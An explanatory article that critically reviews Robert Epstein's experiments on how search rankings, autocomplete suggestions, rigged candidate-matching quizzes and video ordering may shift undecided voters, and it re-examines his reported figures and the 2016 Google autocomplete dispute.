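# Robert Epstein's search suggestion effect and other named online influence effects

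## What are Epstein's named effects, and how does he measure them?

The search suggestion effect (SSE) is the influence of autocomplete suggestions (the phrases a search engine offers as people type) on what people search for and, through the results, on their opinions and votes. Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology (AIBRT), a nonprofit in Vista, California, named the effect. Since 2013 he and his co-workers have named and measured about a dozen ways online platforms might influence opinions. Most of the experiments use a design they first applied to search results.

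That first effect is the search engine manipulation effect (SEME), the shift in opinions or votes caused by search rankings that favour one side. Epstein and Ronald E. Robertson published it in August 2015 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reprints the paper in full. The paper's premise is that people click the top results. In one analysis of about 300 million clicks, the first result drew 32.5% and the first page 91.5%. Epstein and Robertson asked how ranking results to favour one candidate would affect undecided voters.

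The five experiments had 4,556 participants: three in San Diego with 102 each, one online with 2,100 Americans, and one with 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 parliamentary election. In the American online experiment, the number of people who said they would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1% after a single search session. In India it rose by 10.6%.

In later papers Epstein kept the design but replaced the search results with a quiz score, a series of videos or a spoken answer. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) kept the search results but tested topics other than elections. They found that support for the favoured view increased by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay.

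### One session, step by step

Epstein, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*, set out the standard procedure clearly. A participant in the United States, usually someone from an online pool of paid survey-takers, does the following in one sitting:

1. Reads a short paragraph about each of two Australian politicians, about 120 words long and deliberately bland.
2. Rates each politician on 10-point scales for overall impression, likeability and trust, marks a voting preference on an 11-point scale, and then picks one of the two as if voting right now.
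3. Looks at the content under test. In a SEME experiment this means up to 15 minutes with Kadoodle, a mock version of Google with five pages of six results each. The results and the web pages behind them are real.
4. Answers the same eight questions again.
5. Says whether anything about the experience "bothered" them and, if so, types out what it was.

Epstein randomly assigns participants to three groups that see different versions of the content. Two are bias groups, one for each candidate, and the third is a neutral control group. In the SEME experiments, all three groups can open the same 30 pages, but the pages are listed in a different order for each group. Independent raters score the pages beforehand. One bias group sees them ranked from most favourable to candidate A to most favourable to candidate B, and the other sees the reverse. In the control group of the later experiments,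 pages favouring each candidate alternate. Since random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, a gap that opens between them afterwards comes from the ordering.

Counterbalancing controls for a smaller problem, which is that people tend to prefer whatever comes first on a list. Epstein and Robertson cited an experiment in which the candidate at the top of the ballot gained 15% in votes for that reason alone. The researchers vary which name comes first from one participant to the next so that this preference cancels out. The experiments are also double-blind. In San Diego, neither the participants nor the assistants who supervised them knew the hypothesis or who was in which group.

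Epstein uses Australian candidates because he wants undecided voters, and Americans seldom have a view on Julia Gillard against Tony Abbott (2010) or Scott Morrison against Bill Shorten (2019). In the quiz experiment, Epstein and colleagues excluded 42 people who rated their familiarity with Morrison or Shorten above 3 out of 10. Among the rest, average familiarity was 1.15 for Morrison and 1.07 for Shorten.

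This provides participants with no existing opinions of the candidates, but it probably makes the effects larger than they would be among voters who know them. In the American online experiment of 2015, the increase was 38.7% among people with low familiarity and 19.3% among the rest. The Indian participants, who rated their familiarity with the three leading candidates at between 7.7 and 8.5, shifted even less. The Indian experiment also differed in having three candidates, a live campaign and no neutral group, so familiarity may not account for the whole gap.

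### Vote manipulation power

Epstein's main measure is vote manipulation power (VMP). Pool the two bias groups, let p be the number of people who chose the favoured candidate before seeing the content, and let p′ be the number who chose that candidate afterwards. Then:

VMP = (p′ − p) / p × 100

If 50 of 100 people favour the candidate at first and 67 do at the end, the VMP is 17/50, or 34%, although the candidate has gained only 17 of the 100 voters. This is because the VMP is relative to the candidate's initial support. A candidate who starts with 20 supporters and gains 17 has a VMP of 85% but still loses by 37 to 63. For a candidate who starts with 80, the same gain is a VMP of 21%.

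VMP equals the winning margin when voters are evenly split at the start. In the example, the final count is 67 to 33, a margin of 34 points, because each voter who switches adds one vote to one side and takes one from the other. The two measures differ when the initial split is uneven. With 40 initial supporters, a VMP of 34% gives a final count of roughly 54 to 46, a margin of about 7 points.

This matters for the formula with which Epstein and Robertson estimated the largest margin that biased rankings could control in a two-person race:

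W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u the share of those who are undecided. With 80% online, 10% of them undecided and a VMP of 25%, W is 2%. The arithmetic holds if the undecided voters are evenly divided at first, in which case only one in eight of them has to switch, not one in four. Epstein's own summaries are unclear about this difference. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) wrote that the 2015 study showed shifts in the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", but a VMP of 20% or 80% does not mean that 20% or 80% of undecided voters shifted.

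The two ways of reporting can be compared using the vote counts that Epstein and Robertson published. The net gain here is the number of extra votes for the favoured candidate divided by the number of people in the bias groups.

| 2015 experiment | Votes for favoured candidate, before → after | VMP | Net gain | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego, no mask | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22% | 75% |
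| 2. San Diego, light mask | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 28% | 85% |
| 3. San Diego, stronger mask | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16% | 100% |
| 4. US online, stronger mask | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 19% | 91.4% |
| 5. India, 2014 election | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% | 99.5% |

Experiment 4 is the most reliable of the American results because its bias groups had 1,400 people, compared with 68 in each San Diego experiment. A net shift of nearly one in five is large for a few minutes of searching.

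The India experiment is the only one of the five conducted with real voters during their own election, and its overall VMP of 10.6% is well below the "20% or more" in the paper's abstract. Epstein and Robertson got closer to 20% in two ways. Midway through, they adjusted the rankings on the advice of a local consultant, and the VMP was 9.5% among participants before the change and 12.3% among those after it. They also recalculated the overall VMP without 56 people whose responses they called oppositional, which raised it to 19.8%. The counts add up only if those 56 are the people who abandoned the favoured candidate after searching. Epstein and Robertson argued that a company with detailed user profiles would not send biased rankings to such people. That may be true, but they identified these people by their results, and removing everyone who turned away from the favoured candidate will raise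 any such figure, so 10.6% is the better figure to use.

The 80% figure repeated in Epstein's later papers comes from one subgroup, the moderate Republicans in experiment 4, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 62.5% to 97.5%. Epstein and Robertson called their demographic groups "overlapping and somewhat arbitrary".

### Did anyone notice?

Epstein claims that biased content influences people and that they do not notice the bias. The evidence for the second claim comes from the question about being "bothered". The researchers search the typed replies for words such as "biased", "slanted" or "skewed", and they count participants as aware only if they reported being bothered and also used such words.

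They do not ask directly whether the content seemed biased, because a leading question prompts people to claim they noticed something when they did not. But the indirect question counts people as unaware if they saw the slant and did not mind it, did not bother to type an answer, or described it in words that were not on the list. Epstein and Robertson conceded that they had probably undercounted awareness. A follow-up paper, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), described the measure as a lower bound. So "99.5% showed no awareness" describes only what people wrote, and the share who noticed nothing could be a good deal smaller.

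Masking makes the bias harder to spot by mixing in some content that favours the other side. In experiment 2 the researchers swapped the results in positions 4 and 27, and in experiment 3 those in positions 3 and 28, so the first page held five results for one candidate and one for the rival. In San Diego, the share of people who showed awareness of the bias fell from 25% without a mask to 15% with the lighter mask (experiment 2) and zero with the stronger one (experiment 3). Online, 8.6% noticed the bias despite the stronger mask. It is hard to tell from the San Diego experiments whether masking reduces persuasion, because the samples were small and the confidence intervals for all three VMPs overlap. Many people notice the bias when it is not masked. In Epstein and Li's experiment on artificial intelligence, 38.2% did.

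In 2015, people who noticed the bias seemed to move further than those who didn't, though one would expect them to resist. In experiment 4, the VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who showed awareness and 36.3% among the other 1,280. The intervals around the two figures overlap, so this result alone was weak evidence. The 2017 study found a wider and statistically significant gap, 67.9% against 36.8%. Epstein and Robertson suggested that people trust search rankings so much that they take visible bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better.

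That may be right, but participants were not randomly assigned to notice. Those who noticed also clicked more on lower-ranked results, so they searched differently from the start. The VMP for any subgroup also depends on how many of its members favoured the candidate beforehand. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) found the reverse pattern in an experiment with biased answer boxes above neutral search results.

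Warnings give a firmer test because the experimenter controls who gets one. In the days before the British election of May 2015, Epstein and colleagues recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries and gave them rankings that favoured David Cameron, Ed Miliband or neither. With no warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% of experiment 4. A banner stating that the rankings favoured one candidate cut it to 22.1%. Adding a label beside each result, showing which candidate it favoured, cut it to 13.8%, and people who saw the labels spent more of their time on lower-ranked pages. Among people who saw only the banner, those who noticed the bias no longer shifted more than the rest. Only alternating the results between the candidates, which largely removes the bias itself, eliminated the effect.

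The authorship of the 2017 paper is disputed, though its data are not. The published version names David Lazer and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University as co-authors with Epstein and Robertson. AIBRT omits Lazer and Wilson from its publication list and says there that they had no part in the original research and that Epstein has asked the publisher to withdraw the article.

### From one effect to a series

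Epstein extended the work beyond search rankings because he sees the same danger in other content that platforms generate on the spot, such as search suggestions, answer boxes and video recommendations. He calls these "ephemeral experiences", a term he attributes to leaked Google emails. This content appears briefly, may influence the user, and leaves no stored record. Epstein and Li argued that if it tilted an election, nobody could document the effect afterwards.

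In his December 2023 testimony, Epstein listed a study of video order, then under review, as the YouTube manipulation effect (YME). Epstein and Flores (2024) published it under a new name in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*.

The table below follows AIBRT's list of publications. The differential demographics effect and the social media effect appear there only as papers given at meetings of the Western Psychological Association. In *The Social Media Effect (SME)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) used a mock version of Facebook to test reminders to vote.

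| Effect | What it concerns | Year | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine manipulation (SEME) | Order of search results | 2015 | PNAS |
| Answer bot (ABE) | A single answer from a voice assistant or answer box | 2022 | PLOS ONE |
| Targeted messaging (TME) | Messages to a chosen group of users only | 2023 | PLOS ONE |
| Search suggestion (SSE) | Autocomplete suggestions | 2024 | Computers in Human Behavior |
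| Opinion matching (OME) | Scores on a candidate-matching quiz | 2024 | PLOS ONE |
| Video manipulation (VME, earlier YME) | Order of videos and the "up-next" suggestion | 2024 | PLOS ONE |
| Multiple exposure (MEE) | Repeated exposure to similar bias | 2025 | PLOS ONE |
| Multiple platforms (MPE) | Similar bias on several platforms | 2025 | PLOS ONE |
| Digital personalization (DPE) | Biased content tailored to the user | 2025 | Computers in Human Behavior |
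| Differential demographics (DDE) | Differences between demographic groups | 2024 | Conference paper |
| Social media (SME) | Reminders to vote in a social media feed | 2025 | Conference paper |

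## Can autocomplete suggestions change votes?

Epstein's work on search suggestions grew out of a viral video. On June 9, 2016, the pop-culture channel SourceFed alleged on YouTube that Google was hiding negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton, then the presumptive Democratic presidential nominee. CNN Money (2016) reported that typing "Hillary Clinton cri" into Google brought up "crime reform" and "crisis", while Bing and Yahoo offered "criminal charges" and "crimes". According to Google Trends, which compares the popularity of searches, "Hillary Clinton crimes" was a more popular search than "Hillary Clinton crime reform". SourceFed found no such difference between the search engines for unflattering terms about Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump, according to The Washington Times (2016). A short version of the video drew more than 25 million views on Facebook. In late September, Trump told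 a rally in Wisconsin that Google was "suppressing the bad news about Hillary Clinton", Fortune (2016) reported.

### Was Google protecting Clinton?

Google (2016) acknowledged filtering suggestions in a June blog post, soon after the video appeared. It said that its algorithm avoids completing a person's name with "offensive or disparaging" terms and that the filter follows the same rules for everyone. The company had legal reasons to filter, since it had lost court cases in Italy and Japan over suggestions that linked named people to fraud or crime. In a 2020 post, Google said that people should not compare autocomplete with Google Trends, as SourceFed had done, because autocomplete also uses location, language and freshness rather than just listing the most common searches.

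The dispute is over whether the filter treated Clinton differently from other people. Several checks in June 2016 found that it affected suggestions about others too. Rhea Drysdale, who ran a search-marketing company, showed that "Donald Trump la" produced "laughing" but not "lawsuits". In Mediaite's *Viral Video Accuses Google of Manipulating Search Recommendations to Help Hillary Clinton*, "Bernie Sanders com" produced "commercials" on Google and "communist" on Bing and Yahoo. In a PolitiFact fact-check, *Did Google adjust its autocomplete algorithm to hide Hillary Clinton’s problems?*, Graves (2016) got no suggestions for "Casey Anthony cri" or "George Zimmerman cri". Juries had acquitted both people in murder cases. Graves rated the allegation "Mostly False". Negative suggestions about Clinton also appeared. Matt Cutts of Google, whose posts Search Engine Roundtable collected, pointed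 out that people looking for bad news about her tended to leave out her surname, and that "hillary in" brought up "hillary indictment" first.

The filter was uneven, though. Graves found that "Donald Trump rac" did produce arguably offensive suggestions. Epstein (2016) described other cases in *Research Proves Google Manipulates Millions to Favor Clinton*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He and his co-workers had tried hundreds of election-related terms, using proxy servers and clearing their cookies so that Google could not tailor the suggestions to them. They got four suggestions for "anti Trump" and none for "anti Hillary". Google completed the nicknames Trump had given his Republican rivals but would not suggest "crooked Hillary", a popular search. Google never fully explained why. It told Search Engine Land only that it was not favouring Clinton, and that a full name,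 as in "Lying Ted Cruz" or "Crooked Hillary Clinton", produced no suggestions for either politician.

Epstein also reported counterexamples. "Anti Clinton" and "anti Hillary Clinton" both produced negative suggestions, and he wrote that SourceFed had "overstated its case". But he suggested that Google might have left such exceptions in to confuse people. That makes the theory very hard to test, because missing and visible negative suggestions both count as evidence for it.

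A more basic problem with the comparison to Bing and Yahoo is that suggestions come largely from what an engine's own users type, and the three engines have different users. King (2016) raised this objection in *Dr. Epstein, You Don’t Understand How Search Engines Work*, a post on a search-marketing firm's blog. Bing's users were older, and people who never change their computer's default search engine may also be people who look for damaging information about Clinton. King admitted that this was a guess, but the comparison has to rule out such differences. He also noted that Bing powered Yahoo, which makes the agreement between those two weaker evidence. The engines also had different filters. With different users and filters, one would expect different suggestions even if nobody at Google had a preference in the election.

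A better test would compare Google's own suggestions for many politicians of both parties, using the same negative terms on the same day and known search volumes. SourceFed, Epstein and Google's defenders all relied on selected examples. The 2016 evidence therefore shows that Google filtered suggestions about people unevenly, but it does not show that Google favoured Clinton.

In 2020, Google began removing autocomplete predictions that could be read as claims for or against any candidate or party, according to Fox Business' *Google scrubs biased autocomplete suggestions from 2020 election searches*. Google still lists that rule on its help page.

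### Which suggestions do people click?

Regardless of what Google did in 2016, Epstein argues that such filtering could influence voters because of negativity bias, the tendency of negative words and events to draw more attention than neutral or positive ones. If people are drawn to negative suggestions, a search company could help a candidate through what he calls differential suppression, which means removing negative suggestions for that candidate and leaving them in for the opponent.

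Epstein, Aries and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments, reported in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*. They posted the paper as a preprint in August 2023, and AIBRT dates the journal version to July 2024. The figures here are from the preprint.

In the first four experiments, participants looked at lists of search suggestions on a survey page and either picked the one they would be most likely to click or typed a term of their own. They did not run any searches. Experiment 1 had 609 participants, ran from July to October 2016, and used the two candidates for vice president, Tim Kaine and Mike Pence. Each name came with two lists, which were identical except that one had "scandal" where the other had "office". "Scandal" drew 41.6% of the choices, compared with the 20% expected if people picked at random among five options, and 5.8 times as many choices as "office".

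The preprint reports that undecided voters chose "scandal" 14.8 times as often as "office". That ratio comes from 57 clicks against 4, so a few different choices would have changed it greatly. The percentages behind it also do not match the reported sample size. Epstein and colleagues list 155 undecided voters, who would have made 310 choices, and 57 out of 310 is 18%. The preprint's table gives 51.8%, which would be right for 55 people. If 155 is correct, undecided voters chose "scandal" slightly less often than chance would predict.

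Experiment 2, with 1,126 participants, varied the position of "scandal" in the list. People chose it nearly half the time when it came first and less often the lower it appeared. The ratio of "scandal" choices to neutral choices fell from 5.8 to 2.6, which suggests that "office" had been an unusually unappealing alternative. Partisans more often chose scandals about the opposing party's candidate. Conservatives chose "Kaine scandal" 51.0% of the time and "Pence scandal" 24.0%, and liberals showed the opposite preference.

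For Experiment 3, Epstein and colleagues used published ratings of how positive or negative words are (their valence). The 542 participants imagined looking up Donald Trump's grandfather, Frederick Trump. They chose "suicide", rated 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 9, with a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.10 for each of the more pleasant words. The words were matched for how common and how exciting they are, but not for how much they would tell someone about Frederick Trump. *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017), a conference report on the first four experiments, gives "fashion" and "holiday" as examples of the alternatives. Someone might well click "Frederick Trump's suicide" ahead of "Frederick Trump's holiday" out of curiosity. The experiments are good evidence that people click on words like "scandal" and "suicide", but weaker evidence that negativity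 alone is the reason.

Experiment 4 is the source of Epstein's claim that four suggestions give a search company the most control. The 302 participants saw lists of two, four and eight, each with one negative word in it:

| Suggestions in the list | Chose the negative one | Chose any suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 70% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 23% | 84% |

Longer lists dilute the negative suggestion, but they also make people less likely to type their own term. People were most likely to click the negative suggestion when the list had two suggestions, and the 51% figure already accounts for those who typed something else. Epstein and colleagues instead say that a list of about four makes this click most likely. They got that number by plotting each trend as a percentage of its maximum and finding where the two balance, so it is a compromise between two goals. The experiment tested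 only three lengths.

The number matters to Epstein because Google showed four suggestions on computers from 2010 until October 2017, when it went back to ten. The preprint dates that change to about three weeks after the team "first went public" with its findings. But by then Epstein's Sputnik article was a year old, and he had presented the argument about four suggestions at a conference in April.

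### How does a suggestion move a vote?

Only Experiment 5 measured votes. It was a standard SEME experiment, with 340 American participants and Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott as the candidates, but it added a step before the search results. One group skipped this step. The others saw a candidate's name in the search bar with four suggestions below it and had to click one.

Participants who clicked a positive suggestion saw search results ranked in favour of the named candidate, while those who clicked a negative one saw the same results in reverse order, favouring the opponent.

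Epstein and colleagues report each group's vote manipulation power (VMP) but not the vote counts. Their breakdowns by sex and age, together with their test statistics, fit only one set of counts:

| Suggestions shown | People | Votes for the candidate, before → after | VMP | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 48 → 67 | 39.6% | 81/19 |
| Four positive | 91 | 45 → 67 | 48.9% | 74/26 |
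| Four negative | 82 | 37 → 22 | -40.5% | 27/73 |
| Three positive, one negative | 84 | 40 → 37 | -7.5% | 44/56 |

"The candidate" is the one named in the search bar or, where there were no suggestions, the one whom the results favoured.

In the last row, one negative suggestion among four attracted 45.2% of the clicks. Nearly half the group therefore read results that favoured the opponent, which roughly cancelled out the effect of the results the others read. Without the negative suggestion, the candidate would have had an advantage of about 24 votes in 100.

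In Experiment 5, the suggestions changed votes entirely by sending people to different results. People who saw four positive suggestions got the same rankings as people who saw none, so any gap between those two groups would come from the suggestions' wording. The gap is small for groups of this size. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, an earlier white paper by Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), shows a gap in the opposite direction, with 37.1% for no suggestions and 35.6% for four positive ones. There is no sign that reading a suggestion changes anyone's mind. Experiment 5 measures the search suggestion effect and SEME together, and SEME accounts for the persuasion.

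Experiment 5 also builds in the link between negative suggestions and one-sided results. On a real search engine, someone who clicks "Tim Kaine scandal" will find pages about scandals, but those pages won't necessarily be sorted from most to least favourable to Mike Pence, and they might include a report that clears Kaine. The experiment does not measure how one-sided real results are after a negative suggestion.

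Independent work supports the general idea that the wording of a search can shift opinions through the results it brings up. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, randomly assigned people to see the results of differently worded searches. According to Scientific American, people who saw results for "nuclear energy is good" viewed nuclear power more favourably afterwards than those who saw results for "nuclear energy is bad". Seeing results for caffeine's "health benefits" rather than its "risks" made people more likely to choose a caffeinated drink. Neither test involved autocomplete or candidates.

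### Can suggestions turn 50/50 into 90/10?

The best-known claim about the effect is that differential suppression can turn an even split among undecided voters into "more than a 90/10 split". No group in Experiment 5 reached that split. The most lopsided result was 81/19, in the group that saw no suggestions, which had started at 58/42. From an even start, a VMP of 48.9% gives about 74/26.

In the 2018 white paper, Epstein and colleagues got the 90/10 figure by adding one group's 35.6% shift towards a candidate with four positive suggestions to another group's 43.4% shift away from a candidate with four negative ones. The total was a margin of 79 points, or roughly 90 to 10. They seem to have reasoned that a voter might look up both candidates and be influenced both times. But both groups saw the same results in the same order, and nobody saw them twice. Adding the shifts means assuming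 that a second viewing would have as much effect as the first, even though many of the people open to persuasion would already have switched.

The sum in the preprint is harder to defend. It adds the figure for the group with no suggestions (39.6%) to the figure for the group with four positive suggestions (48.9%) to reach 88.5%. Both groups saw the same rankings, so the sum counts the effect of the rankings twice.

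The two reports probably describe different data. The white paper has 661 participants and the preprint 340. Epstein and colleagues submitted a summary of the white paper's results on September 19, 2017, and the preprint gives that same day as the start of its data collection. The white paper's other two figures, 1.8% for the mixed list and -43.4% for the all-negative one, are close to the preprint's, which is reassuring if the experiments were separate. The preprint lists the 2018 conference paper as one of its sources but doesn't explain why the numbers differ.

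The preprint's own groups allow a more realistic estimate. Suppose a search company suppresses negative suggestions for candidate A only, and half of the undecided voters look up each candidate. Those who look up A are like the group shown four positive suggestions, where the named candidate gained 24 votes in 100. Those who look up B are like the group shown the mixed list, where the named candidate lost about 4, so A gains about 4. On average A gains 14 votes in 100, which turns a 50/50 split into 64/36. That would still be a very large effect, but the estimate assumes that everyone clicks a suggestion and that the results behind it are as slanted as those in the experiment.

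### Could it have moved 2 million votes in 2016?

Epstein first put a number on this in the Sputnik article, where he wrote that autocomplete alone might shift between 800,000 and 3.2 million votes. At that point he had asked 300 people which suggestions they would click and had measured no votes. In the preprint, Epstein and colleagues estimate that differential suppression could have shifted 1.48 to 2 million votes to Clinton, in four steps:

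1. Of the 138.8 million people who voted, at least 20% were undecided six months earlier, or about 27 million.
2. Between 60% and 80% of those used search engines to look up election issues, which leaves 16.2 to 21.6 million.
3. About 23% click on suggestions, which leaves 3.7 to 5.0 million.
4. Of those, 40% switch to the favoured candidate, which gives 1.48 to 2 million.

In the fourth step, Epstein and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 40% from the 90/10 claim to the group that saw four positive suggestions. In that group, the favoured candidate's votes rose from 45 to 67 out of 91, a net gain of 24 in 100. Using 24% instead reduces the total to between 0.9 and 1.2 million votes. The lead this would create, which they put at 3 to 4 million, falls to about 1.8 to 2.4 million. The 14 in 100 from the more realistic case gives a shift of roughly 500,000 to 700,000 votes.

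The third step probably errs in the other direction, because 23% is the share of searches in which people click a suggestion, and over six months many more than 23% of people would click one at least once. The larger uncertainty comes from the assumptions that Google suppressed the suggestions consistently, that the results behind them were as one-sided as the mock ones, and that all other influences on these voters cancelled out.

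Epstein was more cautious in an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, saying that the effect will vary in the real world and that what his team measured is "likely the upper limit of that impact". He added that real users meet the same bias many times and that the exposures add up, which would make the effect larger.

### Would anyone notice?

The preprint's abstract warns of votes shifting "without people knowing", and the white paper's full title includes "Without People's Awareness". The researchers did not ask participants in either study whether the suggestions seemed biased. In the preprint, 37.0% of participants who had seen suggestions appeared to notice bias in the search results, as did 41.0% of those who had not.

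Epstein and colleagues have two replies. The first is that they did not use masking in this experiment, and masking sharply reduced the number of people who noticed in earlier SEME studies. That is a fair point about the results, but they have not shown that the suggestion effect stays as strong when the results are masked.

The second is that real suggestions appear for a fraction of a second, so few people would notice a bias in them. But people who barely glance at a list are also less likely to be drawn to a negative word in it. The click rates in all five experiments come from people who had to read the list and respond to it.

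A better argument for their view is that someone who types a candidate's name and gets four bland suggestions can't tell that a fifth has been suppressed. SourceFed noticed the missing suggestions only because it compared three search engines.

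## Can rigged quizzes, video playlists, single answers or targeted messages change votes?

In his search and video experiments, Epstein showed everyone the same web pages or videos and changed only their order. In his experiments with quizzes, voice assistants and Twitter feeds, he gave participants invented information, and the quizzes and Twitter feeds produced his largest shifts. Believing a false statement is different from being swayed by the order of a list, so the size of a shift means little unless we know what the participants saw.

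### Do people follow a false quiz score?

The opinion matching effect (OME) concerns quizzes that match voters with candidates. These quizzes began as a paper test in the Netherlands in the late 1980s and are now common across Europe. Epstein and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in nine countries, which found that the quizzes raise turnout and influence how people vote. Those studies were of honest quizzes, so Epstein and colleagues tested a rigged one.

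In their experiment, 773 Americans read about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten and then answered 8 or 16 political questions on a mock website, DoodleMatch. The researchers ignored the answers and, after a five-second loading bar, showed people in the bias groups an 85% match with one candidate's views and a 25% match with the other's. The control group saw a 42% match with both.

The vote manipulation power (VMP) was 75.5%. The paper does not list the votes, but its VMPs and test statistics imply these counts:

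| Quiz | People in bias groups | Votes for favoured candidate, before → after | VMP | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 questions, easy to read | 129 | 66 → 117 | 77.3% | 91% |
| 8 questions, hard to read | 132 | 63 → 123 | 95.2% | 93% |
| 16 questions, easy to read | 121 | 71 → 107 | 50.7% | 88% |
| 16 questions, hard to read | 128 | 61 → 111 | 82.0% | 87% |
| All | 510 | 261 → 458 | 75.5% | 90% |

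This is a huge effect by any measure. Of the 249 people who first preferred the other candidate, 204 switched.

Hard and easy quizzes appear to have been about equally effective. Among people who first preferred the other candidate, 82% switched after a hard quiz and 81% after an easy one. Epstein and colleagues were surprised that the hard quizzes seemed to work so much better, since neither kind contained any information about the candidates. But the VMPs differed mainly because the groups differed in initial support. In the group with the lowest VMP, 59% already preferred the favoured candidate, which left fewer people to win over.

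Opinions of the favoured candidate changed much less, rising by about half a point on the 10-point scales for impression, trust and likeability. That makes sense, because a matching score measures how far people agree with a politician, not whether the politician is honest or pleasant.

None of the 510 people in the bias groups reported noticing any bias, and Epstein and colleagues call the effect "completely invisible to users". But the questions favoured neither candidate, and the participants had only two bland paragraphs to check the score against, so they had nothing slanted to notice. Epstein and colleagues themselves say that users cannot judge whether such a score is accurate.

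People who want to vote for a candidate who shares their views have a good reason to choose the one who scores far higher on an apparently neutral quiz. An honest score of 85% would presumably have moved just as many votes, although the experiment had no honestly scored group for comparison. The result therefore looks more like a reasonable response to deception than hidden persuasion. A dishonest quiz could still do harm by exploiting people who are trying to make an informed choice. The effect should be smaller among voters who know the candidates, as it was with search rankings. Epstein and colleagues accept that their participants' lack of knowledge may explain part of its size.

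They also have no evidence that the effect lasts, and suggest that a rigged quiz would most affect people who take it on election day or the day before. They don't currently consider OME a serious threat to democracy because anyone can post a quiz. They estimate that the dating app Tinder could have shifted 1.3 to 2.4 million undecided voters by faking the results of its 2016 "Swipe the Vote" feature, but they have no evidence that it did.

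### Are real quizzes biased?

For the same paper, Epstein and colleagues wrote bots that answered real online quizzes at random, generally 300 times each. They tested websites until they found two with strongly uneven results, which took 15 websites. The other 13 seemed relatively fair.

One of the two was My Political Personality, a small nonprofit's quiz that matched people with a party. It matched the bots with the Democrats 144 times, the Republicans 84 times, the Libertarians 72 times and the Greens never. The other was the political typology quiz, which Pew Research Center (2021) published alongside a study that sorts Americans into nine groups by their political values. An even spread would have been about 33 results per group, but the quiz placed the bots in the Ambivalent Right 102 times and never in the Progressive Left. The four right-leaning groups together came up 197 times and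 the four left-leaning ones 75 times.

Pew Research Center did not design its quiz groups to be equally likely for someone who clicks at random, although Epstein and colleagues argue that random answers to a fair quiz should not favour any party or group. *Are online quizzes secretly changing your vote?*, a PsyPost news article (Dolan, 2025), repeats their assumption. Pew surveyed 10,221 Americans and sorted them by their scores on 27 items, using cluster analysis, a statistical procedure that puts people with similar answers together. The quiz compares a person's answers with those of the resulting groups, according to Pew's *How we identified your typology group* (2021). The groups therefore depend on which opinions tend to go together in real people.

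A bot's random answers rarely go together in that way. The Progressive Left makes up 6% of the public and has very liberal views across a range of issues, according to a summary of Pew's findings on the blog Exploring the Problem Space, *Before the debate part I*. Suppose a quiz has 16 two-option questions and the most liberal group requires at least 14 liberal answers. A bot answering at random would land in that group about once in 480 attempts, so more likely than not it would never do so in 300 attempts. The same quiz could still classify every real progressive correctly.

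This does not explain why the results leaned to the right. One possible reason is that random answers would be expected to land in a group with mixed views, such as the Ambivalent Right, which accounted for more than half of the right-leaning results. Another is that if most Americans give the liberal answer to a question, a bot that chooses it only half the time will look more conservative than the average person. These are guesses, but the audit cannot rule them out. Finding out whether the quiz misplaces people in one direction would require testing it on real people whose politics are already known.

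Epstein and colleagues concede that a quiz made in good faith could fail their test. But they argue that even if random answers should lead to the Progressive Left only one time in 50, the chance of never getting it in 300 attempts would be 0.002. They chose the one-in-50 rate for the sake of argument, however, and the true rate could be far lower. They also write that the two quizzes "are still shifting opinions systematically", although the audit did not measure anyone's opinions and Pew's quiz does not recommend a candidate.

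### Does the order of videos change votes?

To test the video manipulation effect (VME), Epstein and Flores built DoodleTube, a mock version of YouTube. It opened with a list of videos for the search "Australian Prime Minister Election". When participants clicked on one, it played beside a column of recommendations. The top one was the "up-next" video, which started automatically unless they picked another. Participants could not turn this feature off and had to watch for 10 to 15 minutes.

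Everyone had access to the same 40 videos, and Epstein and Flores ordered them for the three groups in the same way as the results in the search experiments. In the second experiment, they masked the bias by swapping the video in position 2 with the one in position 39, and the video in position 3 with the one in position 38, so that two of the top three videos favoured the other candidate.

| | No mask | Mask |
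|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 959 | 491 |
| VMP | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Average shift on the 11-point voting scale | 1.95 | 1.97 |
| Showed awareness of bias | 33.0% | 14.6% |
| Share of watched videos that were "up next" | 56.8% | 60.7% |

The abstract gives a total of 1,463 participants, but the two samples add up to 1,450.

The mask more than halved the share of people who noticed the bias, without weakening the effect. On the 11-point scale, people moved by almost exactly the same amount in both experiments. The VMP was higher with the mask, probably because the experiments differed in how many people supported the favoured candidate at the start. About one person in seven still noticed the bias with the mask, though Epstein and Flores write that masking could reduce awareness "perhaps to zero".

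The videos also changed what people thought of the candidates, mainly by lowering their opinion of the one the videos were biased against. Without the mask, the average overall impression of that candidate fell from 7.01 to 4.82 out of 10, while that of the favoured candidate rose only from 7.07 to 7.42. This is good evidence that 10 to 15 minutes with a one-sided playlist can persuade people who know almost nothing else about two politicians.

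The up-next video's contribution is less clear. According to the abstract, preferences shift "especially when" this video favours the candidate, but Epstein and Flores never varied it separately from the rest of the list. People watched many of the up-next videos, partly because these played automatically.

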